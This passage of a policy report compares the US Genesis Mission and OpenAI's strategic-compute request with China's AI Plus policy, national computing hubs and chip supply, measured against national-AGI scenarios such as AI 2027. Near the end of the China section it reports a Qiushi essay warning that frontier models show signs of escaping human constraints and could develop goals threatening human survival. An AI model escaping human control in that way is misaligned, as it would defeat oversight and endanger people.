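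On May 26, 2026, OpenAI wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress, asking them to address the shortage. Lehane (2026), who had asked the White House for tax credits and a reserve of raw materials in October 2025, argued in the new letter that the government needed "strategic compute", a ready supply of chips, data centers, energy and technical staff, so that it could run the best AI models for national security whenever it needed them. He said this capacity should be dedicated, secure, "refreshable" and "available under government control".

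Lehane's main example was Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Because the laboratory already had it, researchers there could run OpenAI's o3 securely for national security work soon after the model became available. Models improve every few months but data centers take much longer to build, so an agency that waits for a new model before ordering computers will always be behind. The argument is strongest for cyber defense, where a better model could help attackers as soon as they get access to it.

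Lehane also compared strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the oil that the government stores in case of a supply crisis. The comparison is imperfect, as he partly acknowledged. Oil keeps for decades, whereas chips become outdated within a few years, so the government would have to keep replacing them. Leaving expensive chips idle until an emergency would also be wasteful. A better model might be a reserve that scientists use in normal times and give up in a crisis.

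The letter doesn't specify a funding amount, a draft law or an agency to run the reserve. OpenAI only encourages Congress and the administration to "work together" on the best approach, and offers to help. It has a commercial interest in the reserve, because a government with more computers could run more of OpenAI's models. OpenAI is also asking for capacity to use models that companies have already trained, and a government could provide all of it without developing any frontier model or taking control of a developer.

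It is hard to identify any result of the letter. The $9 billion that the White House approved to help spy agencies catch up on AI can't count as a response, because the *New York Times* had reported it four days before the letter. Lehane cited that report and wanted something more lasting than a one-time payment. No compute reserve was publicly known by early December. OpenAI's October pledge to the Genesis Mission gave scientists access to company products, which is useful but isn't the government-controlled capacity Lehane had asked for.

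### Could Genesis grow into a national AGI project?

Someone who expects the government to take over AGI development could find several of the necessary parts in the Mission. The order requires the platform to follow rules on classified information and supply-chain security, and requires "the highest standards of vetting" for users. Agencies are starting to combine data they used to keep separate. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs will use the Energy Department's supercomputers to train models on veterans' health and genetic records. The NNSA and the Pentagon plan to use AI agents to design and test parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. An institution that can already handle secret weapons research would be well suited to running a secret AI project.

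Some of the research is also relevant to AGI. The December awards included $30 million for a consortium led by Argonne to build "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering, and AI that improves AI is central to both of the main scenarios. Gil has also used the language of a race, telling Congress that an adversary who adopted these methods first wouldn't be 10 percent better but "1,000x better". The small budget doesn't rule out later growth, since the atomic bomb effort also began with very little money.

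But the atomic bomb effort aimed to build a bomb from the start, and the Genesis Mission has a different purpose from The Project. Gil said at Brookhaven that "AI is a tool, and computing is a tool", and described the aim as better science. In October 2026 the department started to call its work "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", which sounds much more like the scenarios, but the new name doesn't indicate a new goal. The projects under that label are specialized scientific tools, including a digital copy of a fusion device, a larger database of RNA structures and better ways to extract rare-earth elements. The same announcement still calls several of them "AI".

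The Mission is also open in ways that a secret AGI project could not be. Aschenbrenner imagined a few hundred researchers at one secure site, while hundreds of institutions will use the Genesis platform. Precautions such as vetting these institutions would be necessary even if nobody were trying to build AGI, because some of the data is sensitive and some of the science is dangerous. In a commentary on the order, the legal research group LawAI cited biotechnology as a field where the government needs to update its oversight of research that others could misuse.

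The government also depends on private developers for its best general-purpose models, which scientists reach through the platform's gateway. The developers keep the weights, the training methods and the staff. A national AGI project would need all three, and nothing in the Mission brings the government closer to having them. For now, the Mission is a real and fairly ambitious science program whose name and historical comparison suggest something much larger. That judgment would need to change if the department used Solstice to train a general-purpose frontier model or required participating developers to share their weights.

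| Question | Grade for the Genesis Mission |
|---|---|
| Who pays? | Partial: hundreds of millions of dollars in federal awards, plus about $2.5 billion in company pledges |
| Who owns the computers? | Partial: some laboratory machines belong to the government, but Oracle probably owns others |
| Who decides their use? | Partial: the department chooses the challenges and teams, while companies control the services behind their credits |
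| Is research pooled? | Partial: agencies, laboratories and companies share data and tools, but frontier developers keep their methods and weights |
| What can the state compel? | None |

The last grade follows from the text of the order, which applies only "consistent with applicable law" and gives the Energy Department no new power over private companies. Developers could avoid the vetting and security rules by not using the platform.

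## China's AI Plus policy

China's main AI policy, AI Plus, is supposed to bring AI to almost every part of the economy, while the Genesis Mission brings it to American science. The State Council, China's cabinet, published AI Plus on August 26, 2025, a month after the White House released its AI Action Plan. The policy promotes the use of AI across provinces, factories, schools and hospitals. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the Chinese government reacts to the American lead by gathering researchers and chips in one place.

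### What the State Council asked for

In 2025, China's State Council issued its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In China, "opinions" are policy documents that set goals for ministries and provincial governments. These opinions cover six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The proposals include virtual teachers and the use of AI in crop breeding, elder care and the supervision of public tenders.

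A second part lists eight kinds of support, including data, compute, open-source software, training and state investment. The State Council also wants work that goes beyond adoption, including research on new model architectures and breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. The opinions never mention AGI and contain no budget. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, coordinates the work, while ministries and provinces decide how to carry it out.

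The State Council's main targets cover "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It wants their "penetration rate" to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It also wants China to have fully entered an "intelligent" stage of economic and social development by 2035, but it set no numerical target for that goal.

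### Seventy percent of what?

Smart terminals include AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots, home appliances and wearables. The list in the Chinese original, 国务院 (2025), ends with a phrase meaning "and other applications", so the category is open-ended. The bigger problem is that the percentage's denominator is unclear. It could be the share of people who own such a device, of devices in use, of new devices sold, or of businesses that use AI. A country where 75 percent of adults owned an AI phone and 20 percent of firms used agents would meet the target if it measures ownership but fall far short if it measures business use. If phones count, people replacing their phones could meet much of the target without any factory changing how it works.

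The United States Studies Centre in Sydney found no guidance on how to measure the target, and writers have interpreted it differently. *China's AI blueprint* (2025), an editorial in the state magazine Beijing Review, restated it as the penetration of "AI technology". *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an American Affairs essay on Chinese industrial policy, described it as 70 percent "deep integration" of AI with the six fields. The State Council listed deep integration as a separate goal and gave no number for it.

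Beijing doesn't appear to have published a national rate for 2026, and the other evidence is thin. In August, 魏 (2026) reported that a survey of 200 manufacturers by the national statistics bureau's Hefei team found AI was clearly helping them upgrade. But Hefei has spent years building an AI industry, so it's probably well ahead of most cities.

Sales, however, suggest more limited use. After visiting Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) reported in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that chatbots and other text models earn little money inside China, and that Chinese developers increasingly depend on foreign customers. Low revenue doesn't prove that few people use the models, because many are free to download, and a factory that runs one on its own computers pays the developer nothing.

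### From the State Council to Hangzhou's budget

Ministries turned the opinions into plans for their own sectors. The *“AI + Education” Action Plan*, translated by CSET, cites the opinions as part of its basis. In January 2026, the industry ministry and eight other agencies issued a plan for manufacturing with targets that officials can count, unlike a penetration rate. By 2027, they want three to five general-purpose models in use in factories, 1,000 industrial agents and 500 demonstration projects. They will also pick 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*.

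Some local governments set more ambitious targets than Beijing had asked for. In December 2025 the general office of the government of Chongqing, a city with the rank of a province, issued a plan with a target of over 70 percent for 2026, a year ahead of the national schedule, and over 80 percent for 2027 (重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案*, 2025). The early target is less ambitious than it looks because nobody has defined what to count. 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), a longer plan issued in July 2026, keeps the national figure of over 90 percent for 2030 and adds that the core industries of the city's "intelligent economy" should exceed 250 billion yuan (about $34 billion).

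Officials' careers give them reason to promise a lot. American Affairs explains that provincial and city leaders win promotion by producing visible achievements in the sectors Beijing favors before their terms end. When a policy works in one place, ambitious officials elsewhere copy it. Graylin's contacts said that superiors assess regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. AI adoption isn't on that list, and replacing workers with software could hurt a leader's record on jobs and social stability. This gives local governments more reason to attract AI companies than to automate existing businesses.

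Zhejiang, the coastal province where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, shows how the words become money. The State Council wanted more smart terminals, and Zhejiang adopted a plan for companies that make them. The trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2026) reports that the plan's target is over 500 billion yuan (about $70 billion) of revenue by 2027 for the larger companies in the industry. The provincial capital, Hangzhou, offers several kinds of support, which American Affairs describes:

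- Computing vouchers refund up to 60 percent of what an AI company spends on renting compute. The program comes to 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) over four years, and a single voucher can be worth up to $1.1 million, against $140,000 to $200,000 in most places.
- A state fund of about $13 billion, which the city is still developing, will invest in companies from chips to applications.
- A developer that makes a model open source gets 1 million yuan. A product for manufacturing or heavy industry earns five times as much.

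The last two rewards are a fair guide to the city's priorities. All these sums are planned totals, which may differ from what companies receive.

A national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) requires provinces to contribute their own money. The Bank of China announced plans for 1 trillion yuan of AI funding. In *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (DigiChina, 2026), one specialist reported in March that some large banks were aiming to increase loans to innovative companies by about 30 percent. State bodies are also customers, and the developer Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips largely because public-sector buyers had come to expect it.

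Some of this began before AI Plus. The Bank of China announced its plans in January 2025, seven months before the opinions, and the NDRC had been encouraging computing vouchers since December 2023. The policy probably enlarged some of these programs and gave officials a reason to start others, but adding up everything that now carries the AI Plus label would exaggerate its effect. The White House's $5 billion figure probably exaggerates the effect of the Genesis Mission in the same way.

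Competition between local governments can also waste money. Kendra Schaefer, a contributor to the DigiChina forum, describes local governments racing to build data centers to meet digital targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them.

### General AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 the National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy through 2030. It mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the 2021 plan, and includes an AI Plus action plan. It supports government purchases of computing services, shared datasets and lower computing costs for small companies. It also calls for the central government to coordinate where new data-center capacity goes, in order to restrain the race to build it.

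The plan mentions general AI once, briefly, encouraging the "exploration of development pathways" toward 通用人工智能. In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan prefers to translate the term as "general-purpose AI", meaning a tool with many uses, and considers the phrase only a near mention of AGI. Paul Triolo translates it as "artificial general intelligence". Under either translation, "exploration" is a weak word for a document that elsewhere uses the language of storming fortified positions, and the plan gives no date for it. The government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, doesn't mention AGI.

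The plan leaves companies a good deal of freedom. Leading firms that work on state-funded technology projects get more say over their technical approach, partners and spending, which suggests that the government is not preparing to merge its AI developers.

### Is Beijing trying to build AGI?

Many China specialists think that Beijing cares mainly about using AI and is not racing to AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Xi Jinping sees AI as an "across-the-board enabler" of many industries. Sheehan thinks that Americans judge each new development by whether it brings AGI closer, and that China's leaders don't. The opinions, the Five-Year Plan and the work report all fit this reading, as does Hangzhou's decision to pay more for a factory product than for an open model.

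Others think China is pursuing both. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who admits to being an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese developers are more serious about AGI than most people believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot name it as their goal. In a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was plainly devoted to it. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) writes that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The blogger has the impression that Chinese companies have started to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

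These two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the evidence for the first is mostly about the government and the evidence for the second is mostly about companies. For this comparison, the important question is whether the state backs the companies' goal, and to some extent it does. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, as Graylin and colleagues report, and its valuation depends partly on expected state support. But a stake in one developer is much less than a national program, and the stake's significance depends heavily on its size.

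The definition of AGI also makes the distinction less clear. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese developers define it as AI that is "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. They contrast this with American ideas of a godlike machine. Yet AI that can do human work is close to what most forecasters mean by AGI, and it would be enough to set off several triggers in the American scenarios.

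In one version of the second reading, AI Plus itself leads to AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. If they are right, putting AI into thousands of factories is a form of frontier research. Qian suspects that each country's vision reflects its existing strengths and weaknesses, which for China are strong manufacturing and too few advanced chips. Probably the most important uncertainty in the debate is whether Beijing prefers adoption because it thinks the benefits are there or because it lacks the means to race. More chips wouldn't change much in the first case but might change a lot in the second.

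American Affairs argues that the central government has not yet settled on one approach and is letting several proceed, which fits the evidence best. The first reading describes policy so far well, but it is a poor reason to be confident that China won't build AGI. China's leading developers are trying to build it, and the state isn't stopping them.

### A warning in the party's journal

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that suggests the leadership's interest in AI may extend beyond practical uses. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential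 risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs cautions that some may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay about international rules. Most of the rest is about deepfakes, cyberattacks, poor countries' lack of computing power and the harm done by other countries' export controls. The timing may have been partly diplomatic, since Xi met President Trump three days later and Trump said afterward that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Still, *Qiushi*'s website (求是网) republished the passage on November 27 in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors were evidently comfortable with it.

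The essay also helps settle a disagreement among visitors to the July conference. Alvin Wang Graylin concluded that Chinese regulators cared mostly about controlling content and that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far, while Triolo thought official attention to such risks was growing. By November, Triolo's view looked more accurate.

In the American scenarios, alarm about an intelligence explosion helps push governments to take over, but 青原 doesn't propose a takeover or a slowdown. The essay recommends laws, technical monitoring and emergency plans to keep AI under human control, and in the same paragraph it asks for room for companies to experiment and for wider use of AI in the "real economy". Other officials have also warned about AI while supporting its development. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that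 in September the minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime, while Beijing rejected American calls to slow down.

### Why the policy spreads AI without gathering it

| Question | Grade for AI Plus |
|---|---|
| Who pays? | Partial: vouchers typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting compute, and state funds and banks invest and lend |
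| Who owns the computers? | Partial: governments hold stakes in some AI companies |
| Who decides their use? | None: subsidies favor some uses and Chinese chips, but companies choose |
| Is research pooled? | Partial: the state supports shared datasets and open models, while developers go on competing |
| What can the state compel? | None under the opinions, which give instructions to officials and not to companies |

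The last grade covers only AI Plus. China's existing rules on algorithms and content do bind companies, and a company that ignored a clear signal from Beijing would be taking a risk. Charles Sun, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks companies follow the state's priorities mainly because incentives make that the most attractive option before anyone has to require it.

AI Plus is a clearer case of mobilization than Stargate. Public money lowers the price of compute for companies that might otherwise have gone without it, and officials across the country benefit personally from finding more users. The same incentives work against centralization. A mayor who needs results before the end of a term wants the company, the data center and the tax revenue in their own city, and gains nothing from a national site in another province. Matching requirements strengthen this preference, since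 a province that has put in its own money will want it spent nearby.

Companies also have reasons to resist closer ties. Graylin and colleagues report that central and local governments are seeking shares in startups, and that firms planning to expand abroad often refuse because state ownership can put off foreign customers. Open models are another obstacle to anything like the secret collective in *AI 2027*, because once a developer publishes its weights, both American and Chinese competitors can study them.

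China's AI industry is centralizing somewhat, mostly through the market. The July conference had far fewer competing models on display than the year before, when there were more than 100. The Five-Year Plan also encourages state firms and agencies to give up their small private data centers and rent from large cloud companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Only about 28 percent of Chinese organizations' computing had moved to the cloud, by one official estimate, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States, so if the campaign succeeds, a few companies could manage much more of the country's compute.

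## China's state computing programs and chip supply

AI Plus mostly creates demand for AI, while separate state programs are meant to supply the computing power. These look more like the CDZ in *AI 2027*, because Beijing picks the regions for large data centers, is linking the centers together, and restricts which chips some of them may buy.

By the end of June 2026 China had 2,185 exaflops of "intelligent" (AI) computing capacity, 177 percent more than a year earlier, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives 788 exaflops of 16-bit operations for June 2025, which fits that growth rate, so the new total probably uses the same measure. An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second:

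2,185 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.99 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.2 million H100e

By this rough conversion, all of China's officially counted AI compute is about twice what Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's full Abilene campus.

### Eight hubs, each the size of a region

The best-known program is East Data, West Computing, which the NDRC, the state planning agency, launched in 2022. Eastern cities produce most of the data, while western regions have spare land and energy, so the agency designated eight national hubs and encouraged companies to build there. Construction Briefing's *China invests $6.1 billion in data centre projects* reports 43.5 billion yuan of investment over two years. *China accelerates the large-scale and green development of its computing infrastructure* gives a later official total of over 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion), with 1.95 million standard racks. The larger figure covers investment the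 hubs have "driven", which probably includes a lot of company money.

More than 80 percent of China's AI capacity was in the eight hubs in March 2026 (CGTN, 2026). A hub can be as large as a province, so the capacity is less centralized than that share suggests. Guizhou, in the southwest, has 50 data centers built or under construction, and companies and governments there invested more than 22 billion yuan in computing facilities in 2025, according to China Daily (2026). The province's capacity nearly tripled that year to over 150 exaflops. In Qingyang, in the northwestern province of Gansu, AI capacity passed 100 exaflops by the end of 2025, and the provincial government is aiming for more than 150 in 2026 (China Daily).

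The hubs also have many owners. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that 20 of the country's 30 leading private computing companies are in Inner Mongolia, with combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan. State telecom companies are building too. China Mobile has contracts for over 7 GW of AI data centers, though this, like OpenAI's 10 GW, is contracted rather than operating capacity. The hubs are intended mostly for businesses in the east, which rent computing from whoever runs the machines.

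The program has probably affected where China builds data centers more than how much capacity it builds. But Inner Mongolia would have attracted some of these companies anyway, because wind and solar power there costs about 0.35 yuan ($0.05) per kilowatt-hour and the climate is cool enough for data centers to run without mechanical cooling for nearly ten months a year.

### Vouchers, cheap power and state funds

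Local governments also pay some of the users' costs, partly through computing vouchers like Hangzhou's. Vouchers leave the computers with their owners and let recipients choose what to run on them. Little public evidence shows how much extra computing the vouchers have produced, since some recipients would have rented the same chips at full price. Officials are now trying out "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks" to make renting easier for small firms.

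In late 2025, local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly began cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that use Chinese chips. The discount compensates owners for the extra electricity these chips need to do the same work as foreign ones.

State investment funds put money directly into companies. The third phase of China's main chip fund started in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) from the finance ministry, state banks and other state investors, much more than the 60 billion yuan in the national AI fund. It finances chip production, and earlier phases bought shares in SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker. The funds give the state part ownership of suppliers, but the suppliers' chips go to many customers.

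A much larger program was still a draft in early discussions in June 2026, and its details could change. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported that the NDRC and other agencies were preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state firms would run most of them. According to Bloomberg (2026), the money would come mainly from government debt, including bonds of more than ten years, and from state investment funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital.

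If Beijing adopts the plan, it would be the largest public payment for AI computers in either China or the United States. But $295 billion over five years is $59 billion a year, and the biggest US technology companies are together spending more than ten times that in 2026, mostly on AI computing.

In September the industry ministry published its own plan for the communications sector, with 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) of investment in information infrastructure by the end of 2030 and a target of 9,800 exaflops. The two plans probably overlap, so adding them together would double-count some capacity. By the conversion above, 9,800 exaflops is about 9.9 million H100e, half of what manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

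### What "unified" means

The draft is also meant to move the target date for the national unified computing network from 2030 to 2028, according to TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan*. In July, officials described the network as a decades-long effort to make computing as easy to get as electric light, China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports. The two timelines are compatible if the data centers are connected by 2028 and the rest of the work comes later.

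So far the network consists of monitoring, cables and a marketplace. By March 2026 a national platform for monitoring and dispatching work covered 1,370 of China's 1,880 exaflops of AI capacity, or about 73 percent. China has built more than 70 transmission channels between hubs and other regions. The marketplace has over 10,000 business users and more than 200 providers.

Suppose a company in Shanghai needs 200 chips overnight. The platform can find a data center in Gansu with that many free, send the job and its data there, and return the results in the morning. The data center's owner keeps the machines and collects a fee. This works well for thousands of separate jobs, especially if they can wait a little. But computing power is less interchangeable than electricity, because a job written for Nvidia chips needs adapting before it will run on Huawei's.

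Training a frontier model is one enormous job, and its chips have to communicate constantly. In a common method, each group of chips processes different data and works out how the model's weights should change. The groups then combine their results before starting the next step. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one full set of changes takes up 2 terabytes. Sending that over a link of one terabit per second takes 16 seconds:

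2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹² bits per second = 16 seconds

A training run has many thousands of steps, so delays in moving data between distant data centers could leave expensive chips waiting much of the time. Distance adds to these delays, since light in optical fiber takes about 8 milliseconds to travel the 1,600 kilometers between Inner Mongolia and Guizhou. Inside one data center, a great many short links carry the data in parallel. Epoch AI notes that more capacity at a single site makes it easier to train more capable models.

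Training across distant sites is possible because developers can compress model updates or exchange them less often. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* relays the strongest claim for this approach, that a Chinese test network linking 40 cities reaches 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. But Introl is an infrastructure vendor, and the percentage means little unless we know the size of the model and how often the sites had to communicate.

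Chinese companies still seem to prefer keeping chips in one place. In July, Huawei showed a system that joins 8,192 of its chips so that software can treat them as one computer. By September it had a 15,488-chip version, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). If a national network could do the same job across provinces, companies would have less reason to build such systems.

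### Unused capacity during a shortage

Huawei can't meet demand inside China, as Shilov's title indicates. Yet Chinese computing facilities were 71.4 percent utilized in mid-2026, according to an industry ministry figure reported by B360 Nepal. That is almost exactly the rate Epoch AI assumes for a typical large data center, so the figure alone isn't alarming. But it averages very different facilities, and it's unclear whether a rented but idle server counts as utilized.

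China can have both a chip shortage and unused capacity because chips are in the wrong places or run the wrong software. It already had 633 large data centers and 60 AI computing centers in 2023 (Hanso, 2025). In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer describes many small, scattered installations that compete for the same limited supply of AI chips and can't allocate them as efficiently as a large cloud company.

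Officials have responded by trying to make more use of existing machines. He Baohong, chief engineer of a research academy under the industry ministry, said in September that the focus of policy had shifted from building facilities to whether businesses can find, schedule and use them. The network is part of this effort, since it can route work to half-empty data centers. Schaefer thinks Beijing is taking this approach because it can do little more to speed up chip research but can reduce waste fairly quickly.

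The network is therefore a response to scarcity and bad planning. A government that had already put its chips in one place would need it much less.

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published in November 2026, provides the best outside look at a large Chinese site. It estimates the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Huawei, which describes itself as owned by its employees, owns the AI chips there.

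Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's usual method of estimating power from the cooling units visible in satellite images. They excluded one of the campus's three zones because it had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. The other two zones had four finished buildings with capacity for 286 megawatts of IT power. Blurred fan blades, water vapor and parked cars suggested that three of the four were running.

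Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of what Huawei had sold about four months before each building opened. They estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C equals about 0.76 H100e, so the total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That would give Horinger 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, or about an eighth at the top of the range.

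Some of the space is probably empty. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies a reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent for the surrounding development zone, and puts the three working buildings at 170 megawatts. Huawei's chips also deliver less computing power for their electricity, with about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power at Horinger compared with about 1,240 at Abilene, calculated from Epoch AI's figures.

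Horinger will not catch up soon either. Epoch AI expects the fourth building to open in December 2026 and a fifth in early 2028, which would bring the total to 141,000 H100e. Epoch AI could not confirm a report that the campus may eventually have as many as 50 buildings. The campus has roughly 4 percent of China's officially counted AI compute, and after a broad search Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it.

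One possible exception is a 1 GW data center that the developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) has built entirely with Chinese chips. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a report that the company had switched on part of it by July. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, a full gigawatt would hold nearly 500,000 H100e, about six times Horinger's total. Epoch AI's search probably would not have missed a site that size if it had been fully running, so most of it was probably still empty or waiting for chips.

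### Where the chips come from

Huawei is China's biggest AI chip designer, and SMIC makes most of its chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the 910C. SMIC still discards many of its large chips because of defects.

Even this "domestic" supply has depended heavily on Taiwan. Through a Chinese proxy company, Huawei obtained about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon inside a finished chip) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in breach of US export controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that together these dies could match about a million H100s. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that by March 2026 Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips, which contain two dies each, and 600,000 of its 910B chips, which contain one. Those chips would take about 2.4 million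 dies. SMIC made some of these, but the dies from TSMC would have been enough for all the chips, and Huawei can't count on getting another such stock.

Memory is now the tighter limit. AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory to feed them data, and US controls restrict China's access to the best of it, which foreign companies make. *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI's summary of its research, puts Huawei's production of AI compute at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it got from within China in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

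Smuggled chips have mattered more than smuggled memory so far. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute. Trade records broadly support this, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggled chips are difficult for a national program to use because their owners have a reason to hide them.

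Chinese developers also rent advanced chips abroad. Graylin and colleagues heard at the July conference in Shanghai that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind, and that Chinese companies still train frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips through offshore partners. Companies seem to use domestic chips more for running finished models than for training them. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for part of its V4 model's training, but Cunningham notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that "training" covers several stages and that Huawei didn't specify which one.

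### Washington loosens, Beijing hesitates

US export policy changed direction twice in 2025. In April the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules, and in July it agreed to let them resume. In December it also allowed sales of the H200, which matches the H100's processing speed and has more memory. The government charges 25 percent on these sales, and sales of Blackwell chips remain banned (Introl's *OpenAI's $7 Billion Australia Push*).

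Sales of H200 chips to China could have mattered more than any Chinese program. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), which argued against the sales, calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. They would also more than double the country's current official total. But that volume was hypothetical and depended on Beijing wanting the chips.

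Beijing's response was mixed. Soon after the H20 decision, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws in the chip. In January 2026 customs officials reportedly told import agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the government approved a first batch later that month. Chinese developers want the best chips available, but officials want Chinese chipmakers to have customers, and a large supply of H200s would help the developers at the chipmakers' expense.

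Officials have mostly sided with Chinese chipmakers on data centers that use public money. Reuters reported in 2025 that government guidance required new data center projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the core technology under the draft 2-trillion-yuan plan. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) warns that limited chip production could delay the plan past 2028.

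The rule costs the government nothing directly, but it makes state-funded data centers slower and more expensive to run. It also pushes the best foreign chips toward private companies. That is nearly the reverse of the scenario in *AI 2027*, where the state gathers the best hardware for its own project.

### How close is this to the CDZ?

In the scenario, more than 80 percent of newly acquired chips go to one site, the CDZ, from mid-2026. No real Chinese data center is known to come close to that share. Huawei's own flagship site had received about 11 percent of all the 910C chips sold, and at least two other sites are about as large.

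There is no single lead company either. Huawei leads in chips, but it supplies many developers that are building separately. Besides Z.ai's site, DeepSeek is planning its own gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei chips, according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. DeepSeek is the obvious candidate for the role of DeepCent because of its reputation and the state's stake in it, and a cluster that size would make it a much stronger candidate. To match the scenario, the state would still have to give DeepSeek its competitors' chips or researchers, and as far as outsiders know, it has done neither.

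The chip rules are a weak version of central allocation because they determine which chips a state-funded buyer may have, but not which buyers get them. Huawei cannot meet demand, so someone must be deciding which buyers wait, and officials may well have a say. There is no public sign that they favor one developer over all the others.

| Program | Who pays? | Who owns the computers? | Who decides their use? | Is research pooled? | What can the state compel? |
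|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Data, West Computing hubs | Partial | Partial: state telecom companies and private firms | None: the state influences location | None | None |
| National unified network | Partial | Partial: machines stay with their owners | Partial: a state platform can dispatch some work | None | None known |
| Vouchers and power subsidies | Partial: vouchers typically cover 30 to 60 percent of rent | None | None | None | None |
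| State chip and AI funds | Partial | Partial: stakes in suppliers and developers | None known | None | None |
| Domestic-chip rules | None | None | None | None | Partial: state-funded projects must buy Chinese chips |
| Draft 2-trillion-yuan plan | Partial, but mostly public debt | Partial, but mostly state companies if they own what they run | Unclear | None | Partial: at least 80 percent Chinese technology |

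The state plays a larger part in China's programs than in any of the American measures, especially as an owner. China Mobile and China Telecom are state-owned, and Beijing could set priorities for their data centers. Under this report's test of control, their computers already count as the state's.

### What outsiders could miss

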